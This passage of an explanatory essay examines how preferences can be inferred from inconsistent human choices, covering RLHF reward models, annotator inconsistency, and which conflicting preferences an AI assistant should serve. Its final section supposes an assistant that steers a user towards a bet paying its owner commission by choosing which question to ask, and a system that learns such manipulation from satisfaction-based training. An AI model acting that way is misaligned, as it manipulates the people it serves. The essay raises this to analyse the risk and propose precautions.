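All these models assume that a person knows what she wants from the start, or at least that she always chooses in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Someone new to films may try many genres before she learns that she likes thrillers best, and an observer who assumes her early choices reflect her taste will misjudge it.

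Suppose only that a person learns to choose well, so that her average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then identify her best option about as well as she can, by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But he cannot learn the rest of her preferences. If she always picks thrillers, she may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally. He cannot find out which by watching her for longer, so he will not know what to recommend when there are no thrillers.

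He can learn much more if she follows the Boltzmann model and her estimates of what she enjoys approach the truth. Suppose she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. If β is 1, thrillers are worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth log(30/10) = 1.10 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the error of such estimates. If she learns reasonably quickly and keeps trying every genre, the average error shrinks over time. As in the driving simulation, her imperfect choices reveal her preferences.

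This guarantee does not extend to bid-choice reversals, because it requires a person's estimates to approach the truth, and someone who overprices every $-bet she sees is not getting closer to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not represent bounded rationality, since a person would need perfect knowledge of every option's value to follow it exactly.

### Predicting choices and recognising mistakes

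A good enough predictor might make these models unnecessary. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained on data from many psychology experiments to predict participants' choices. It predicts many kinds of human choice well, without anyone having to specify the biases.

But suppose a system like this could predict the results of the 1990 experiment perfectly. It gives a 74% chance that a participant will favour the P-bet when she is choosing, and 34% when she is setting prices. Both predictions are correct, but they don't show which task leads her to make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes an observer who can predict everything a person will do, so it applies however good the predictor is.

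In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a neural network that learned the planner and the rewards together with no starting point predicted the moves of perfect planners in new grids 72.4% of the time. None of the other approaches exceeded 64%. Yet a machine that used the rewards the network inferred collected only 2.6% of the maximum. The network had found an incorrect combination of planner and rewards that still reproduced the behaviour.

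Evans and colleagues make the same point about the smoker. A model can correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow and still fail to identify what she values. If a shop used the model's predictions as a guide to her interests, it would offer her cigarettes.

A good predictor could still help us find mistakes. Researchers could use it to estimate how people would answer if they had more time, saw the bets described differently or had just heard the case for an axiom, provided it had been trained on data from enough people in those conditions. If most people would then lower their price for the $-bet, that would be a reason to treat the original price as an error, but only for someone who thinks that people's considered answers are a better guide to their values than their first ones. Predictive accuracy can't establish that assumption.

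## Inconsistent human feedback in the training of language models

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. Typically, an annotator reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. Nobody can judge every answer a model might produce, so developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, a second neural network that scores any answer. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires an assumption about how people choose.

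### From comparisons to scores

The usual assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Boltzmann choice model for two options, with β fixed at 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 80% of annotators pick A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 80% also pick B over C, then A scores 2.77 more than C, and the model predicts that 94% will pick A over C, even if nobody has compared A and C.

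The formula carries over several assumptions about choosers:

- Each answer has a single score, so underlying preferences are transitive.
- The score does not depend on which other answer is on the screen.
- Annotators are equally reliable whenever the gap in scores is the same.
- If annotators split evenly, the two answers are about equally good.

Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly, but Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the best known of them relies on the same link between choices and scores.

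Developers also have to make an assumption about what people are judging when they state a preference. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied how people choose between short clips of behaviour. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people prefer the clip with more total reward. But a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit has more reward so far than a car that avoids a crash but scrapes the wall, and most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues assumed instead that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. In a simple grid world, this assumption predicted real people's preferences better and produced behaviour that suited them better.

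### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Annotators can also rate each answer separately. If procedure invariance holds, they should prefer the higher-rated answer in a direct comparison, apart from random errors.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of collecting feedback, using 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better answer in a pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item. They also had the language model GPT-3.5 do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

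| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs of answers for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. Most of these disagreements involved a tie. When neither method produced a tie, people's ratings and comparisons favoured different answers about a third of the time.

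Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so the human results do not show that the way of asking caused the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the combined comparisons of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. This agreement was 62.7%, while agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1% under the same scoring rule, so people who compared answers disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with the raters. The way of asking may still matter, because the 63.1% comes from two sets of combined judgements, which should contain less noise and therefore match better than one person's judgements match a combined set.

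GPT-3.5 did both tasks, so differences between people cannot explain its inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown side by side, and these disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that annotators focus on different qualities when they can see the alternative.

Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers for each of 553 new prompts. People then judged the chosen answers against those from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the gains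 were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, but training on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

Later studies also find that the form of the question affects the answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that every language model tested as a judge often gave scores that conflicted with its own comparisons, particularly on harder material. Human annotators were also inconsistent, and their preferences were not always transitive. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated and compared paintings under matched conditions, and agreed with each other more when comparing. The conflict between scores and comparisons was found in language models, and the second study used paintings, so neither result directly replicates the human experiment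 by Bansal and colleagues.

The analogy with bids and choices is only partial. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that the same person contradicts herself, mostly in a direction they had predicted. Bansal and colleagues do not establish a direction. They report in summary that raters favoured denser answers while people making comparisons favoured accuracy, but in one of their examples the raters penalised an answer for its density and the people making comparisons preferred it. Scale compatibility does not predict a direction either, because no feature of an answer is measured on the raters' scale of 1 to 7. A closer test would have the same people rate and compare the same answers several times, with a prediction about which answers each method would favour.

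### Giving less weight to doubtful judgements

Four recent proposals describe different ways to learn from imperfect judgements. None of the papers introducing them trains a language model on real annotators' judgements, though two test their ideas on other human data.

One approach is to let β vary, so that some judgements count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a judgement. They then set

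β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The estimate depends on which answer the annotator chose, so someone who avoids a common mistake keeps her influence.

Suppose three annotators choose a wrong answer and one chooses the right answer. With β fixed at 1, the wrong answer scores log 3, or about 1.10, more than the right one. Now suppose k is 10, θ is 0.5, and the detector gives a D of 0.8 for each of the three wrong judgements and 0.2 for the correct one. β is then about 0.05 for each wrong judgement and 0.95 for the correct one, and the right answer scores about 2.6 more than the wrong one.

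Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to trigger biases. They simulated the annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training, a language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. After training, it answered 1.8% correctly with a fixed β and 67.6% when β varied.

The method depends heavily on how accurate the detector is. For the 21 biases that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, varying β improved the results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases it recognised with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most one point. Since β cannot be negative, the reward model would still have favoured the wrong answer if all four annotators had chosen it.

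These questions had known answers, which makes biases much easier to define than when someone's ratings of two answers conflict with her choice between them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say could be paternalistic.

### Differences that annotators fail to notice

Annotators may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. A standard reward model treats these cases alike. Xing separates them by writing the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

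η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the annotator would judge the answer to be after considering everything relevant. The attention she gives to the comparison determines β, and η covers other influences, such as the order or format of the answers.

If attention varies between comparisons, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even when every majority is right. Adapting Xing's example, suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The first difference is hard to see, and the second is obvious:

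- 60% choose A over B.
- 60% choose A over C.
- 88% choose B over C.

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by such a large margin, even though most people choose A over either alternative. More votes in the same proportions would not change this ranking.

Xing also proves that votes alone cannot separate Δ, β and η, a result similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's about values and planners. Even when β is known, halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed to tell which answer is better.

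Recording response times as well as choices might help. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some participants were six times as sensitive as others to the difference in closeness. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times contained information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

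Annotation platforms could also record response times, but it is unclear whether these would reveal errors that annotators miss. The experiment varied how close the bars were, not whether people overlooked something important. An annotator who never notices an error may choose quickly and confidently, so the comparison would look easy.

### Fitting a model of how people compare options

Another approach starts from the decoy model by Howes and colleagues, in which people combine rough estimates of value with comparisons of individual features. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turns this model into a method for inferring what people value.

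The original model needs too many simulated choices to be practical for this. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to estimate how valuable each option would seem to a person with given utilities and errors, and another to predict her choice. They could then search for the utilities and errors that best explained a set of real choices. They also built a combined version in which the weight people give each feature can depend on the features of the available options.

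Both versions predicted new human choices better than Bradley-Terry in all four datasets, which covered hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. However, an existing model of context effects did best for cars.

The inferred values could also be checked in the district data, where people had chosen the more compact of two districts and small groups had separately ranked larger sets. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, the values inferred with Bradley-Terry scored 0.16 against the groups' rankings, compared with 0.62 for the new model and 0.53 for the combined version. Decoys cannot explain the improvement, since each choice was between only two districts. This is promising evidence that a better model of choice can recover values as well as predict behaviour, but there were only six sets of rankings, and the result depended on the researchers'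 assumptions about which errors were likely.

De Peuter and colleagues used only simulated people to test whether the method could help designers, and left language models for future work. To apply the method to language models, someone would have to decide which features of a written answer to include, whereas a car has features such as price and range. The model also leaves out the work of reading and interpreting an answer, where annotators may make many of their mistakes. *DeepHalo* (2026) introduces a more flexible neural network for modelling context effects, but flexibility alone does not show which effects are errors.

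### Proposing changes that people can check

An assistant can ask easier questions instead of correcting for poor judgements afterwards. A programmer may reject a complete rewrite of her code because she cannot check it, even if she would like the result. She might accept a smaller change that she can understand.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, represent the probability that a person accepts a proposal as

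1 / (1 + exp(−κ[gain − ρg(d)]))

where the gain is how much she would value the change, d is its size and g(d) is how quickly the difficulty of checking grows with size. The constant ρ sets how much this difficulty matters to her, and κ sets how decisively she responds.

Suppose the gain equals d, the difficulty is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. She accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, one of size 2 half the time, and one of size 3 only 18% of the time, although the largest change would benefit her most. An assistant that assumes she can evaluate everything will take her rejection of the largest change as evidence that she dislikes it.

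Rejections can still be useful. By a standard statistical measure, the assistant learns roughly three times as much about ρ from her response to the change of size 3 as from her response to the change of size 2. It learns little from very small changes, because ρ barely affects her response, or from very large ones, because she is almost certain to reject them. The most informative proposal is one she will probably reject, so an assistant that only seeks acceptance may learn too little about her.

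Zhu and colleagues built a planner that accounts for how each possible response from a person would change its next proposal. In a simulated task where large changes were hard to evaluate, the planner reached the person's preferred goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a similar planner that planned only one step ahead. It had no advantage when changes were easier to evaluate.

All the users were simulated and followed the same formula that the planner assumed. Real people might find some large changes easy to check and some small ones difficult. Constant rejections might also annoy them, which the simulation does not model.

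### Learning when preferences form cycles

All four proposals still assume that each option has an underlying value. *Nash learning from human feedback* drops this assumption. Developers train a model to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another, rather than to score each answer separately. They then treat the choice of answer as a game in which two players each try to produce the answer people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy.

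For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives B the highest score because of its large win over C, so a system that maximises the score will always produce B. The Nash strategy is to produce A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. No answer would beat this mixture more than half the time.

The method also gives a sensible result in the example adapted from Xing, where the majorities do not form a cycle. Most people choose A over both alternatives, so the Nash strategy always produces A, while a Bradley-Terry reward model favours B. But if most annotators overlook an error in A, Nash learning will still favour it.

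Pooled data can contain a cycle even if nobody has cyclic preferences, because people differ or because one person's tastes change. For example, a cycle appears if one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A model that produced each answer a third of the time would give everyone their least favourite a third of the time, whereas a model that learned each person's preferences separately would give everyone their favourite every time. This would not work for someone whose own preferences form a stable cycle, because she has no favourite.

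Xing tested whether a single set of scores could explain votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Removing ties and pairs of models with few votes left 15,001 votes between 32 models. If a single set of scores explained the votes, as Bradley-Terry assumes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from chance. In the actual votes, 4.2% of the pattern could not be represented by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry was true. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

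These real votes are evidence that a single score per model is not quite enough, but the misfit was small and became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. The misfit can also occur without a cycle in the majority preferences, because the sizes of the majorities can be inconsistent with a single score even when the majorities all agree with one ranking of the models. The votes combine many people and prompts, so differences in taste could explain the result as well as differences in attention could.

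Evidence about individuals is more limited. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) reports that between 83% and 89% of each evaluator's choices fitted a ranking based on those same choices. But each evaluator made only 170 comparisons among 130 texts for each claim, so each text appeared fewer than three times on average, which left few opportunities to detect a cycle. To tell cycles in one person's choices from cycles produced by pooling several people's choices, researchers would need each annotator to compare all three pairs in a set of three answers, and to do so more than once.

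## Which preferences an AI system should serve when they conflict

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to choose one of two bets for her while she is on a flight and cannot answer messages. The P-bet is a 0.97 chance of $4 and the $-bet is a 0.31 chance of $16. The assistant has her past responses to these bets. When she chose directly between them, she took the P-bet, and her choices between each bet and sure sums agreed with that. But she put a higher price on the $-bet.

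| | Worth to her, judging by her choices | Her price |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | $3.76 | $3.88 |
| $-bet | $1.54 | $4.96 |

Whichever bet the assistant picks, it will go against some of her answers.

### The choice she would make without error

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy people's preferences, which it should infer from their behaviour. He allowed for mistakes like the losing chess move, so on his view the assistant should work out which bet she would want if she made no mistakes.

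Some economists give governments similar advice. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term *preference purification* for the attempt to work out what people would prefer if they made no errors.

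A purifier would probably pick the P-bet. Behaviour alone cannot prove that her price for the $-bet is the error, but that price conflicts with two kinds of choice, and anchoring on the $16 prize would explain it. The approach is attractive because some mistakes are obvious. People sometimes pay one energy company more than another would charge for the same supply, and an assistant that made the same choice out of respect for theirs would not help them.

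Most cases are less clear. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes loss aversion and replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities. In the earlier prospect theory example, the certain 3,000 had a value of 605 and the 80% chance of 4,000 a value of 515. With the true probability, the gamble's value rises to 609, so someone using this method would gamble on behalf of a person who had said she would take the certain 3,000.

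Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether she made an error. She knew the true probabilities, and her decision weights do not show that she tried to calculate expected utility and got the probabilities wrong. In their view, purifiers imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but never explain how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

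They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is more prominent without making a reasoning mistake. He could invent a fixed preference to be consistent, but it would not be one Joe already had. Similarly, our traveller might understand the two bets perfectly and still not know how much safety is worth to her.

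*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes are consistent. If only structural rationality matters, the assistant can look for a consistent set of preferences close to hers without claiming that an inner agent holds them. This seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology. But she could become consistent either by lowering her price for the $-bet or by choosing it, so the assistant still needs a rule for deciding between them, such as changing as few of her answers as possible.

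Infante and colleagues would accept a modest version of this, which they call *regularisation*. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, and a doctor may likewise adjust a patient's answers to fit a workable model. Infante and colleagues object only to the claim that the adjusted answers are what the patient really wanted.

### Rankings that hold under every question

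In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) take guidance directly from people's choices, without appealing to hidden preferences that might explain them. They describe each choice by its set of options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature such as the wording or the time of day that may affect what a person chooses but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to her welfare. Option x ranks above option y if she never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition.

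Pricing can be one of these conditions. In the 1990 experiment by Tversky and his colleagues, participants sometimes played whichever bet they had priced higher, so setting prices was another way of choosing. Our traveller takes the P-bet under one condition and the $-bet under the other, so neither ranks above the other. She never chooses to have neither bet, so both rank above having none. The assistant may enter her for either bet but should not leave her out.

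Rankings of this kind cannot form a circle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, and someone offered her all three. She has to take one, but she could not take any of them, because each has another ranked above it.

This holds even for the professor who preferred contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he takes A when all three are on offer, then A ranks above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked because he has chosen each when the other was available. An assistant that traded only for higher-ranked contracts would never pay for a series of trades that ended with the contract it started with. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranked more pairs would sometimes overrule a person's choice.

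The drawback is that the assistant will often have no guidance. In a 1990 experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. If one person gave both answers, the assistant could sell her mug for $8 and refuse $3, but would have no basis for accepting or refusing $5. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if we counted every conceivable way of asking, choices might conflict so much that they would be almost useless as a guide.

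Their remedy is to ignore choices people make when they misunderstand their options. An American in London who looks only left before stepping into the road has not chosen to be hit by a car. Evidence about attention, memory or the brain can help identify such misunderstandings. But our traveller understood both bets, so the remedy gives no reason to ignore either answer.

We might also let her decide which of her answers to follow. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this decision would be one more choice, with its own wording and timing, and that her choices alone cannot show why it should have authority over the others. They are right, but their objection is too strict as practical advice. If she landed and told the assistant to ignore her prices, it would be strange to keep treating the bets as unranked. Giving her the last word is a sensible judgement about who should decide.

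### Acting on an incomplete ranking

She may not yet have formed a preference between the bets, in which case no further evidence would reveal one. Slovic argues that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. He cites the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested in 1991 that people have many goals with no common measure, so there may be nothing for them to maximise and their rankings may be only partial.

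If so, the assistant should help her form a preference instead of searching for one. Slovic and two colleagues gave similar advice to researchers who ask the public to put a price on clean air or wetlands, comparing their job to an architect's, not an archaeologist's. An assistant could explain the odds, ask what she hopes to get from the bet, and help her reach an answer she can defend.

The assistant cannot do this while she is on a plane, but it can still act sensibly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent a person as having several utility functions. One of their rules discards an option only if another option beats it on every utility function. Suppose the assistant treats the two columns of the table as utility functions, and she could also have $2 for certain. The P-bet is worth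 more than $2 in both columns, so the assistant discards the $2. Each bet beats the other in one column, so it keeps both bets.

In one model, an assistant can act at once, defer to the person or do nothing. If only one option is left, acting on it is reasonable. If two are left, the assistant should ask the person if it can. If it can't, acting on either option is acceptable and better than doing nothing.

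Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational, because she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Letting the annotators who judge language models say they cannot compare two answers would avoid some of these false signals, and it would also help to record why. If the difference is too small to notice, picking either answer does little harm, but if one answer is kinder and the other more honest, the choice may matter a great deal.

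An assistant that relies on an incomplete ranking can leave a person worse off after several trades. Suppose it holds the P-bet for her and swaps it for the $-bet, since neither ranks higher. It then swaps the $-bet for a 0.95 chance of $4, which is worth $3.61 judging by her choices and $3.80 judging by her prices, since neither of these ranks higher either. She now has a worse version of the P-bet.

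The assistant can avoid this by remembering what it gave up. Under the rule that Benavoli and colleagues use, the same options survive whether the assistant considers them all together or in stages, as long as it keeps every survivor in the comparison. The original P-bet beats the 0.95 chance in both columns, so the assistant should refuse the last swap. An option that is no longer available then affects its decision, and Gustafsson's money-pump arguments rely on the assumption that a rational person would not allow this. But for an assistant acting on someone's behalf, allowing it seems much better than losing her money.

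A more serious problem is deciding what belongs in the table. If her price for the $-bet comes only from anchoring on the $16 prize, the assistant is giving weight to a mistake rather than to a second goal. An assistant that allows for incomplete preferences must still judge which of her answers express something she cares about.

### Reasons, roles and agreement

One way to judge that is to ask why she gave each answer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system should simply maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's combined. They argue that preferences are not basic, either as a description of people or as a standard for how to treat them.

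The student Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed chose the P-bet because he would probably lose the $-bet, but he based his prices on the size of the prizes. The likelihood of losing is a reason to want one bet more than the other, while the size of the prizes was only a reason to name a particular number. If our traveller's reasons are similar, the assistant should enter her for the P-bet. If she had said she wanted an exciting long shot, the $-bet would be the right choice.

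When the assistant does not know her reasons, it could follow the standards of its role, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate. We expect someone who makes bookings for an absent client to follow the client's instructions, and choosing a bet is closer to giving an instruction than pricing one is, so this approach also favours the P-bet.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, suggests where such standards could come from. People with different values would deliberate through a fair process and settle on principles they could all endorse, so that no one imposes a view on the rest. Deliberating over every $4 bet would be impractical, so an AI system would approximate the result, trading accuracy against the amount of computation required. For example, it might follow her direct choices for small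 bets but ask her before acting on large ones.

This may bring the original problem back, because people accept principles partly because of what they want, and the wording of a question may affect which principles they accept. An adviser can also use their role to excuse paternalism, by deciding that no sensible client would want a long shot. Contractualists can answer that people may agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on what to choose, and that a rule needing everyone's agreement is harder to use against any one of them. This answer works well when people disagree with each other, but it helps less when the conflict is within one person and the bet affects nobody else.

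### An assistant that chooses the question

All four approaches are vulnerable if the assistant controls how it asks. Slovic describes an experiment with two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Someone who knew this could get a majority for either programme without lying, by choosing which question to ask.

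Suppose a bookmaker pays the assistant's owner a commission on every $-bet. The assistant asks the traveller only for prices, then enters her for the bet she priced higher. Anyone who checks its records will find that it followed her stated values every time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, we cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. This manipulation could happen without anyone intending it, because a system that developers train to maximise reported satisfaction could learn to ask whichever question draws out the preference that is easiest to satisfy.

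Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives some protection, because a high price cannot rank the $-bet above the P-bet if she would choose the P-bet in a direct choice. But the assistant has to ask both questions, or correctly predict the answer to the one it omits. Purification gives less protection, because a biased assistant can call the inconvenient answer a mistake.

The assistant also cannot always find a neutral question. Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a similar difficulty for doctors, who help to construct a patient's preferences when they explain the treatments. He offered no simple rules, but thought doctors should do this consciously and avoid dominating the patient, which takes much more conversation than a standard consent form does.

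For bets, a few precautions are fairly easy. The assistant could ask for both a choice and a price, show her that they conflict, and explain what she could win or lose with each bet. Someone with no stake in her answer could write the questions, and she could have a record of them. She might still feel some pressure to resolve the conflict in one direction, but she would know that a different question had produced a different answer.
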